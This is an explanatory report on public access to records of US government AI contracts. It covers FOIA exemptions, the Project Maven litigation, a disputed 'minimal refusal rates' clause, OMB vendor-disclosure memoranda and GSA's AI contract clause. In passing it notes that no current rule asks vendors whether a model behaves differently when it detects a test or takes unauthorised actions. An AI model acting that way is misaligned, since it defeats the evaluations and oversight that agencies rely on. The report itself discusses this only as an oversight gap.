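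Agency staff black out the exempt passages, mark which exemption they are using, and release the rest. The requester has at least 90 days to appeal to a more senior official. If the agency has missed its deadline, the requester can sue in federal district court without appealing first. There the agency has to justify what it withheld, usually in a sworn statement, and the judge can read the disputed pages in private.

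### The exemptions that matter for AI contracts

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Judges often defer to the government on national security, but they expect it to describe the harm. In April 2026, the Commerce Department won a case about proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies after identifying specific harms, such as revealing intelligence targets, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive, under a rule quoted in *Turse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). A list of every model the military uses, and where, might therefore be classified even if no single entry would be.

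Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Two such statutes are especially relevant to military AI.

The first protects "critical infrastructure security information" held by the Defense Department. The information must be sensitive but unclassified, and its release must reveal vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure that, if exploited, would probably cause significant disruption or damage. The statute's examples include pipelines, explosives storage, and security at particular bases. An official must also decide in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

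The second, section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, protects material that companies submit while seeking certain awards, including other transaction agreements. It covers proposals and their supporting documents, along with business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence. The protection lasts five years after the department receives the material.

By its wording, this second statute does not cover the signed agreement, the department's own test results, or a risk forecast that a company delivers after the award. But it can keep secret what a company promised in order to win. For standard contracts, a comparable protection for proposals ends once the proposal becomes part of the contract.

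Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information obtained from a company. For decades, many courts asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, after a South Dakota newspaper requested data on how much individual stores received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

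This decision makes it easier for an agency to withhold the results of a developer's safety tests. Previously, the agency had to show that releasing poor results would help competitors. Now it can start by showing that the developer never publishes such results.

Exemption 4 covers only information that comes from the company. In the chatbot example, agency staff ran the January test, so the results belong to the agency. An agency that does its own testing therefore creates records that are easier for the public to get. Negotiated contract terms are harder to classify. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2016 that prices and staffing plans in immigration detention contracts were negotiated, so they were not obtained from the contractors. Other courts have treated contract terms as the company's information.

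Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, such as a memo recommending one vendor over another. It generally doesn't protect the final decision or facts that staff can separate from the advice. It is also hard to apply to drafts that an agency has sent to a company during negotiations, since the company is an outsider with its own interests.

Since 2016, an agency that withholds records under most exemptions must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. According to the Justice Department's summary of *Haleem v. DOD* (2024), the court applied this rule to the Pentagon. For Exemption 4, a federal appeals court has held that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the test that the Supreme Court discarded. The rule does not apply to Exemption 3, so an agency that can find a suitable statute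 has less to prove. This may help explain what happened to the records of Project Maven.

### Five thousand pages about Project Maven

In March 2018, Sam Biddle of The Intercept requested records about Project Maven's use of Google's technology. The Defense Department found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. It cited several exemptions but relied mainly on the critical infrastructure statute.

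The Intercept published the department's justification in 2019. In a December 2018 memo, Lisa Hershman, a senior Pentagon official, acknowledged that releasing the information had some public value. But she argued that any information about Maven could help an adversary find "capabilities and vulnerabilities" in the department's approach to AI, and could ultimately endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page had to be withheld. He called blanket use of this exemption "the path of least resistance" because it spares an agency a detailed review.

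Biddle sued in May 2023. In September 2024, Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Biddle v. Department of Defense* (2024) that the department had not justified its decision. It had not identified the critical infrastructure that the records concerned, and Kelly pointed out that an "approach" to AI is not usually considered infrastructure. The department also had not explained how the records would reveal vulnerabilities. The other half of Hershman's argument concerned "capabilities", which the statute does not protect.

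Kelly also questioned whether the department had properly looked for passages it could release. In two sentences of its sworn statement, the department asserted that staff had checked every line of every document and found nothing meaningful to separate out.

Kelly denied both sides' motions and did not order the department to release anything. He let the department try again, provided that it raised every exemption it wanted to use at once. He could have treated the exemptions it had not argued as forfeited, but declined because of the possible national security interests. The Commerce Department won in April 2026 on a renewed motion, so an agency that fails the first time can still succeed with a better explanation.

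Even so, Kelly's reasoning should make it harder to use the infrastructure statute for AI contracts in general. The statute could reasonably cover a known flaw in a model that helps run a base's power supply, but probably not the price of a chatbot or a clause about who may use it.

A request about a much smaller purchase also produced nothing useful. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a request to the Air Force Research Laboratory about its work with Ask Sage, a company that supplies generative AI to the military. The laboratory released pages that were completely blacked out, although the work was unclassified. The public award record from December 2023 revealed more, including the vendor, the price of $109,490 and the title "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator".

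### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept's lawsuit over the 2025 frontier model agreements produced far more than either of these requests. Working with the legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the news outlet obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its request to the Pentagon was for final, signed contracts and excluded drafts.

One of the documents was P00003, the earlier version of OpenAI's agreement in which the passage on "Mission Models" is still readable. The passage defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines an instruction, usually because its developer has trained it to avoid some kind of harm.

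Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean only that a tool for military planners must refuse less often than the consumer version of ChatGPT, which refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The released text does not list any requests that the model should still refuse, so it is unclear how much the Pentagon wanted to reduce refusals.

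The Intercept asked the government whether this was the signed version, and a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but could not say why the department had released it. He promised a full account, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date. That document does not appear to have become public by early December 2026.

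OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force, but OpenAI's denial is broader. Its spokesperson said the company had "never agreed" to such language and that its signed contract does not contain it. He said the Pentagon proposed the wording and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That statement would be true even if the two sides had signed the clause on February 6 and replaced it on February 27.

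OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, but it is less certain whether OpenAI ever agreed. Both sides signed a separate document on February 6 accepting the contents of P00003, so the dispute is about which text had that number when they signed. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, but OpenAI's explanation is still plausible because negotiators often pass around several versions under the same number, and a FOIA officer could easily pick the wrong file.

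Anyone who obtains a contract this way should therefore check that it is the signed version, even if it came from the government. The modification number, date and page count on the signature page should match the text. The award database can show when officials recorded a modification, but not what it says. Reporters should also ask both parties about the contract before publishing, because the government withdrew its confirmation only after The Intercept did this.

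In a lawsuit, the requester can also ask for a sworn statement identifying the final version, which carries more weight than an email from a lawyer. Asking for drafts as well as final contracts might help. The Intercept left drafts out for a sensible reason, but a complete, dated set would have shown when the clause appeared and whether anyone removed it.

### Prompts and drafts that agencies need not keep

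A FOIA request can only produce documents that an agency has kept. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate records of their decisions and essential transactions. In August 2026, the National Archives, which oversees this duty, issued guidance on how the duty applies to AI. In *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, Graham (2026) reported that there would be no "one size fits all" approach.

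Under National Archives guidance, an AI prompt or answer may become a federal record depending on what staff do with it. The Archives tells agencies to consider whether they relied on the material in a decision, used it for official business, circulated it, or put it into an agency system. According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026), AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules.

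Even material that counts as a record may not last long. Agencies can destroy "transitory" records when they no longer need them, and "intermediary" records once they have created the next version. In the call centre, the letter a clerk sends is clearly a record. The chatbot's draft could be an intermediary record, which the agency may delete as soon as the letter exists. The caller could then get a copy of her letter but no way to find out whether the chatbot or the clerk introduced the wrong income limit.

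Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their interactions with AI. The Archives has a practical argument, since few people would want the government to preserve every request to shorten an email. But in high-impact uses, such as when a model's output is a principal basis for a decision about someone's benefits, the prompt and the answer may be the only evidence of how the agency reached that decision, so agencies should keep both.

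FOIA has its own definition of a record, which depends mainly on whether the agency created or obtained the document and controls it when the request arrives. A saved chat log might therefore be open to request even if the agency had no duty to save it. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, may test this. On July 31, 2026, it requested records of how senior Pentagon officials use generative AI, partly to learn whether they had entered classified information into commercial chatbots. It sued on September 15, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). If the officials' chats were lawfully deleted, winning the case would not recover them.

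### What lawsuits cost and what they produce

Federal agencies had a backlog of about 267,000 overdue requests at the end of fiscal 2024, according to Justice Department figures. Some agencies have tried to reduce their queues without answering requests. In August 2026, a federal court struck down an Energy Department policy that could have closed thousands of pending requests, according to American Oversight (2026), the watchdog group that brought the case.

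A lawsuit moves a request out of the ordinary queue but can still be slow. In the Maven case, *Biddle v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2023), the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia shows that the government asked for three extensions, none of which Biddle opposed. The ruling came 16 months after he sued and six and a half years after his request. Courts can also pause a case while an agency works through its backlog. According to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*, a judge renewed such a pause for six months in October 2026, in a 2024 lawsuit over vaccine records.

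Most of the cost of a lawsuit is legal work, and Biddle had four lawyers from a commercial firm. Court fees are small by comparison: the Maven docket lists a $402 filing fee and three $100 fees for lawyers who needed the court's permission to appear in the case. A court can order the government to pay a requester's legal fees only if the requester has substantially prevailed.

Suing early can therefore make it harder to recover legal fees. In 2024, a court denied fees to First Look Media Works, The Intercept's former parent organisation, in a case against the US Agency for Global Media. The company had sued 55 days after its request and could not show that the lawsuit had changed the agency's position, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 18-23, 2024* (2024). The War Horse sued after only 46 days. A requester who waits longer may have a better claim to fees, but the records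 may describe a model that the agency no longer uses.

Despite these costs, more groups are suing over government AI:

- Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four civilian agencies in October 2025 over unanswered requests about AI in rulemaking. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* lists OMB and GSA among them.
- In April 2026, American Oversight sued for records of how several agencies use Palantir's systems to share personal data.
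- In September 2026, another nonprofit sued for the rules by which the government now oversees frontier models, in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes its description of those rules as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

A case against the IRS may be the most useful for learning about the models themselves. Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher, requested the "data cards" for the agency's AI models, which usually describe the data behind a system. The IRS argued that releasing much of their content could help people evade the law, which is a separate ground for withholding law enforcement records. In October 2026, a judge granted the agency's motion in part and denied it in part, according to the Justice Department. The IRS withholds more than half of its AI uses from its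 public inventory, so even partial access to the data cards could be valuable.

The Intercept's lawsuit is the strongest evidence that litigation can be worthwhile. In July 2026, Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI. Two months later, the lawsuit had given the public contract language that no announcement or award record contained. But OpenAI's oversight terms were blacked out, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' agreements for classified networks.

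FOIA works best for facts that change slowly, such as who has to test a model or what a contract forbids. It is a poor way to find out which version of the model is running today or what went wrong last week. A requester who wants contract terms should ask for a few named documents by contract identifier, because a narrow request gives the agency less to search and fewer reasons to delay.

An agency must post a released record online if people have requested it three or more times, or if the agency expects further requests. Three groups that separately requested the same AI contract could therefore oblige the agency to publish whatever it had released, although the redactions would stay.

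## What vendors must disclose to agencies under federal purchasing rules

What the benefits agency can release under FOIA depends on what the contract required the vendor to provide. Useful records could include the vendor's test results for its chatbot or a letter warning that version 4.1 will replace version 4.0. The White House has issued three memoranda on vendor disclosure since 2024, and a standard AI clause took effect for GSA's contracts in October 2026.

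### How a memorandum becomes a vendor's duty

OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not vendors. A vendor takes on a duty only by signing a contract that contains it, so several other documents are needed before a White House instruction applies to a vendor.

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on "unbiased AI", which requires the large language models (LLMs) that the government buys to be truthful about facts and neutral on ideology. LLMs are generative AI models that answer prompts in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

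The order left the details to OMB, which supplied them in December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the updated policies, a contracting officer requests certain documents in the solicitation and writes a term on the two principles into the contract. The vendor submits the documents with its offer, and the term binds it once it signs the contract.

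M-26-04 gives agencies a lot of discretion. They decide how much information they need and should avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They should add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though at the latest before they exercise an option to extend a contract. If the benefits agency had ordered its chatbot for a year in November 2025, it could have waited until the renewal in November 2026 to add the terms. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

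One advantage of M-26-04 over the rules for award data is that it sets no minimum price. It covers every new solicitation or order for an LLM, so a $1 chatbot order that never appears in the public database should still include the required terms.

### Three memoranda compared

The Biden administration's memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), required the most disclosure from vendors, but it no longer applies. It set special terms for "general use" generative AI, meaning a tool that an agency buys for several offices without knowing every task it will do. Vendors had to document how they trained the model, including the data, the computing power and the people who prepared the data. They also had to hand over the results of their tests and red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), along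 with an account of what they had fixed. Young encouraged agencies to ask about specific dangers, including information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

M-24-18 also required agencies, as far as practicable, to write contracts that made vendors report serious AI malfunctions within 72 hours, or on a timescale that suited the severity. This applied to contracts for AI uses that affected people's rights or safety. A malfunction could count as serious if it harmed someone's rights, damaged property or caused an agency to fail in its mission.

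Most of these requirements were in effect only briefly. For ordinary contracts, M-24-18 covered solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and OMB rescinded the memorandum eleven days later. Contracts for uses that affected rights or safety had an earlier deadline, in December 2024, so some of them may have carried the stricter terms for longer.

The replacement, OMB's M-25-22, had its own 180-day delay and did not apply until September 30, 2025. For almost six months, no OMB memorandum on buying AI applied to ordinary new contracts. GSA announced the $1 ChatGPT offer during that gap.

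M-25-22 dropped the requirements for training documents, red-team results and malfunction reports. It kept the agency's right to test the product, and contracts must still describe how the vendor tests it. If an agency lets the vendor do the testing, the results must, where practicable, be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. For high-impact uses, an agency must also tell vendors what documentation the agency will need, such as the information needed to complete the impact assessment.

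M-26-04 adds to M-25-22 without replacing it. The table compares all three.

| | M-24-18 (2024, rescinded) | M-25-22 (April 2025) | M-26-04 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents from the vendor | Training methods, test and red-team results, fixes | Testing procedures; information for impact assessments | Usage policy, model card, user guides, a contact for feedback |
| Agency's right to test | Required for uses affecting rights or safety | Required | Not addressed |
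| Notice of new AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it | Agencies should consider requiring updated documents |
| Reports of malfunctions | Serious ones, usually within 72 hours | None | None from the vendor; agency staff can report biased output |
| AI inside common products | Exempt | Exempt | Covered if it is an LLM |
| Incidental use by a contractor | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
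| National security systems | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it |

The exemption for common products applies to products that are widely available to the public and have substantial functions besides AI. A word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI features does not qualify. M-26-04 has no such exemption and directs agencies to request information about LLMs built into other software. An agency that buys an ordinary word processor with a built-in LLM must therefore request the model's documents but does not have to secure the right to test it.

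Use is incidental when, for example, a consultant chooses to draft a report with a chatbot though the contract doesn't call for one. The agency might never learn that an LLM had processed its files. M-25-22 partly addresses this by directing agencies to decide when a solicitation should require vendors to disclose such use.

The national security exemption is the largest gap for frontier models because it excludes the Pentagon's classified networks from all three memoranda. M-26-04 still covers the military departments' other systems, so it could apply to a chatbot they use for routine office work. M-26-04 also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source license, although agencies should check those models themselves.

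### What the "unbiased AI" documents would reveal

M-26-04 has a minimum list of four items that agencies must request whenever they buy an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer says what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
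- a way to send the vendor feedback about biased output, for which an email address is enough.

For a frontier model from a large American developer, this list would reveal almost nothing new, because those companies generally publish their usage policies, model cards and tutorials already. The benefits agency's file would still be somewhat useful because it would probably name the model, which the award record does not. But a general model card can't show how often the chatbot misquotes a benefit rule.

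An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use justifies it. This can include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything, and the kinds of output the vendor's filters block. The agency can also ask about the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, any training that took place abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Developers differ in how much of this they publish, so an agency could learn something that isn't public.

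The most valuable item on the longer list covers changes made by companies other than the developer. An integrator can retrain a model on new examples, rewrite its instructions, or add or remove filters. The developer's published model card describes the original model, so it could be a poor guide to the product an agency uses. If the reseller of the call-centre chatbot had loosened a filter, this disclosure might be the only record of the change.

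However, the agency may not be able to get all this from a reseller. Vought acknowledges that the information available through an intermediary depends on whether the developer cooperates, and tells agencies to take that into account when they apply the rules.

The larger limitation is that M-26-04 says any extra requests should focus on actions "directly relevant" to the two principles. An agency could use it to ask how a model answers political questions, but it gives no clear basis for asking whether the model can help with a cyberattack, behaves differently when it detects a test, or has taken actions that nobody authorised. M-24-18 suggested several dangerous capabilities for vendors to document. No current memorandum prompts agencies to ask about these, though they still can under their general purchasing powers, and a good model card may cover them.

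Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms seem right. The bias results on the longer list come from the vendor's own tests, and the memorandum does not require agencies to repeat those tests. M-25-22 lets agencies repeat them if they have the staff.

### GSA's March draft

Under the memoranda, each agency writes its own contract terms. GSA's clause 552.239-7001 provides the same terms for every contract GSA administers, including those in the catalogue other agencies order from. GSA published two drafts of the clause in 2026, and they differ considerably.

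GSA issued the earlier draft on March 6. Several of its terms would have provided information missing from award records and inventories. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to tell the contracting officer, within 30 days of the award, which AI systems it used. The contractor would also have had to give 30 days' notice before making a planned material change to those systems or adding or replacing a company that supplied them.

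The draft separately gave the contractor seven days to notify the agency after finding that a change to a model had materially increased bias, weakened safeguards or reduced accuracy. The notice had to explain the purpose of the change, how the vendor had evaluated it and what new limitations it had found. Because the seven days began when the contractor identified the problem, an agency could be using the weakened model before it received the notice.

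Another term gave agencies time to test a replacement model. The contractor had to make a reasonable effort to offer it alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version was major and 15 days if it was minor. In the call centre, staff could have run their 600 past queries on version 4.1 while clerks kept using version 4.0. They might have found the repealed income limit before it went into 37 letters. The draft did not define "major" or "minor", so a vendor could have shortened the test period by labelling a major update as minor.

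The incident-reporting rule was less helpful. Contractors had to report incidents within 72 hours to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and then send daily updates. But the draft took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which covers threats to the security of data and systems. That definition would include the theft of a database of prompts, but probably not a chatbot giving 37 people the wrong income limit. An agency could report such errors to the vendor as "operational concerns", but the vendor had no matching duty to report them to the agency. M-24-18's definition of a serious malfunction would have been much better for this purpose.

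The draft also required the system to summarise the steps between a question and an answer, including which sources it had searched and, if the product switched between several models, which model it had used and why. An auditor could use this summary to find out whether the chatbot or the clerk had introduced an error.

Other terms restricted what vendors could do with government data, which the draft defined to include prompts and answers. Vendors could not use it to train or improve models for other customers, or to inform their own business decisions. Their employees could look at it only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and had to log each occasion. Vendors also had to keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended.

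These limits protect the people whose case files pass through the chatbot, but they also make safety problems harder for developers to catch. Developers often find misuse and unexpected behaviour by examining how people use their products, and this draft left them little room to do that for government customers. The agency would have to do more of the monitoring itself.

In the most disputed term, GSA sought a license for the government to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on the system refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, but their acceptable use policies would have had little force against government users. The Pentagon made a similar demand in its dispute with Anthropic.

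### The June revision

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that industry objected to the March draft's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components, the license and the informal way GSA was making the rule. GSA extended the comment period and then published a rewritten clause on June 17. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency asked for comments before it decided how to adopt the clause.

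| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | An LLM processes government data; common products and incidental functions are exempt |
| List of AI used | Within 30 days of award | Within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets a date |
| Planned change of model or supplier | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Change that weakens safeguards or accuracy | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | The same, or as soon as practicable if unplanned or an emergency |
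| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order |
| Refusals under the vendor's own policies | Forbidden | No rule |
| Trade secrets | No express exception | Vendor can withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets |
| "Unbiased AI" principles | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to comply | Vendor must "ensure" compliance |

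The change to the list of AI systems hurt oversight by setting a much later deadline. If the benefits agency's order ran for one year, the contracting officer might not have learned which model it used until a third of the year had passed. But the change also made the list more informative. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, contractors also had to name the companies that filled four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product.

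This would have solved the reseller problem, at least for the agency, because the list would have named every company between the reseller and the model. A contracting officer who read that a developer had found a serious flaw could have checked which orders the flaw affected.

The exception for trade secrets is harder to judge. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says it appears to respond directly to industry concerns about disclosure. Agencies rarely need a model's source code or weights to decide whether it suits a task, and handing them over would create a security risk. But "trade secrets" is a much vaguer term, and a vendor could apply it to a system prompt, the sources of its training data or its safety testing methods, all of which an agency might reasonably want to see. An agency that needs any of these should list them in the solicitation,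 before it awards the contract.

The narrower license removed the largest conflict between the clause and the developers' usage policies. An agency's rights would cover only the work described in the contract and the product's ordinary commercial features. This makes the description of the work more important, but outsiders usually can't read it.

### What GSA changed before it adopted the clause

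Robles (2026), in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported in July that industry thought the June version was better but still wanted changes. Most of the remaining dispute was about flowdown, the practice of making a contractor copy terms into its subcontracts. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the duties would extend to companies with no part in the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that some of those companies might not know they were supporting federal work.

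PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that posts a model online has no contract with most of its users, so a prime contractor may have nobody to pass the terms to. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI" terms, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

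GSA adopted the clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA used a class deviation, a formal departure from its own regulation, so the clause applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is supposed to follow. In late November, Zava (2026) wrote in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this process was still to come.

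The clause goes into new GSA contracts that meet its conditions. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to older ones. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says that GSA planned to include the clause in a catalogue update scheduled for November 6. Because the clause is GSA's, it does not automatically apply when another agency writes its own contract or when the Pentagon signs an other transaction agreement.

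GSA revised the clause between June and October. It now covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature, and it expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This improves oversight, because the June exemption for common products might have excluded the office software that many officials use most. But the clause doesn't normally apply to AI that contractors use only internally. Unless the contracting officer says otherwise, a consultant can use a frontier model to analyse an agency's problem and deliver the report without triggering the clause.

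The "unbiased AI" terms are less strict. They require vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM accurate and objective, and they no longer include most of the ban on embedding ideological judgments. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it can stop using a model at any time.

Vendors still have seven days to report a change that materially weakens safeguards or accuracy, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Zava says the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this structure.

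Will does not mention the list of AI systems or the trade-secret exception among the changes, so both may remain from June. But GSA removed its definitions of the four roles, so the duty to name a company for each role can't remain in the same form. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

### A duty that follows the data

The October clause also changed the flowdown terms so that only subcontractors that handle government data have to accept them. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued for this in a comment that Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

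This rule makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that never sees a prompt can't leak it and shouldn't have to log access to files it doesn't have. The rule works less well for information about the model. When a cloud company hosts a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never touch government data, but it knows better than anyone what changed between version 4.0 and version 4.1.

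In that case, the contractor still has to report a change that weakens the safeguards, but it may know only what the developer chooses to announce. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but a developer that handles no government data does not count as a subcontractor. GSA could fix this by separating the two kinds of duty. Data protection terms would apply to companies that hold the data, and notices of model changes would have to come from the developer or from a contractor that has secured the developer's promise to supply them.

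A requirement like that would not suit every open model, because nobody can force an unpaid developer to send notices. It is also less necessary when an agency or its contractor runs a downloaded model, because the model changes only when they install a new one.

Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. Their caution seems right because, although GSA has written useful duties, it had been enforcing them for less than two months by early December.

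### Who can read what vendors disclose

The contracting officer gets the list of AI systems and the notices of changes, and CISA gets the incident reports. The model card and any longer answers about bias go into the agency's files with the vendor's offer. None of the three memoranda requires an agency to publish what it receives, and neither draft of the GSA clause did.

M-24-18 came closest to requiring publication. It told agencies to make vendors of general-use AI document their tests and red-teaming, "including public documentation where feasible". It also said contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing how they test AI or what they find. M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure, so a contract could bar an agency from publishing the results and still comply. M-25-22 also required GSA to build an online library of advice and sample contract terms, but only executive branch agencies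 can use it.

The March draft went further toward secrecy. Under it, a contractor's confidential documents "must not be disclosed by the Government absent specific legal requirements". FOIA is a legal requirement, so the clause would not have blocked requests altogether. But it would probably have made them easier to refuse under Exemption 4, because it would have given every vendor a standard promise of privacy.

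The October clause may also limit what vendors can publish. It introduces the term "government usage context" for records that exist because the government used an LLM and that reveal how the government works. According to Wiley, the definition also covers material that could be used to infer nonpublic "activities, workloads, priorities, or methods". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at GSA's listening session in July.

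The definition is clearly meant to protect sensitive work, since a developer that could see intelligence analysts' questions might work out what they were investigating. But "workloads" could also include the fact that 1,200 call-centre staff send about 9,000 queries a day. A developer might therefore need the government's permission to publish figures on how agencies use its models. Most of these figures would reveal nothing sensitive, and they would help answer one of the questions that are hardest to answer from public records.

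The public has the best chance of getting access to the agency's own test results, which Exemption 4 should not cover. The March draft treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government property, which the government had no obligation to share. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a vendor that knew them could train its model to pass, but that reason does not apply to the overall scores. The benefits agency could keep its 600 queries secret and still publish that 4 percent of the answers in its January test misquoted a rule.

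Vendors have fair arguments for some confidentiality. A detailed red-team report can show attackers how to break a model, and a company may be more candid about a weakness if it expects only its customer to read about it. Companies told GSA a great deal about these risks. The changes Will describes include several that vendors wanted, and none would make their disclosures public.

But much of what the clause collects is not sensitive in most civilian uses. The model's name, its version, the date of the last change and whether the agency tested the replacement would help an outsider far more than a competitor. If the duty to list AI systems survived into the October clause, the contracting officer now learns in writing which model a product contains and receives a notice when it changes. OMB could tell agencies to copy those facts into the award record and the use-case inventory, which would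 require no new disclosures from vendors.

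## The dispute over use limits in military AI contracts

GSA's clause mostly sets out vendors' obligations to the government. Developers also set limits on their customers, usually through a usage policy. In early 2026, a disagreement over two such limits ended with the Pentagon excluding Anthropic from its supply chain. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law allows.

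The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Rita Lin, a federal district judge in northern California. Most of the facts in it are undisputed. Official documents in the case call the Defense Department the "Department of War", the name the administration has used since September 2025.

### Limits the Pentagon had already accepted

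Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat those bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then one of the four prototype agreements of 2025.

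Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

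In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted one source who said Anthropic could see enough to be confident the Pentagon followed its policies, and another who doubted it. Lin's finding supports the second source, but it relies on a sworn statement from Anthropic, which had a reason to stress how little access it had because the government was accusing it of being able to interfere with military systems. The government did not contest the statement, however.

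### From negotiation to stop-use order

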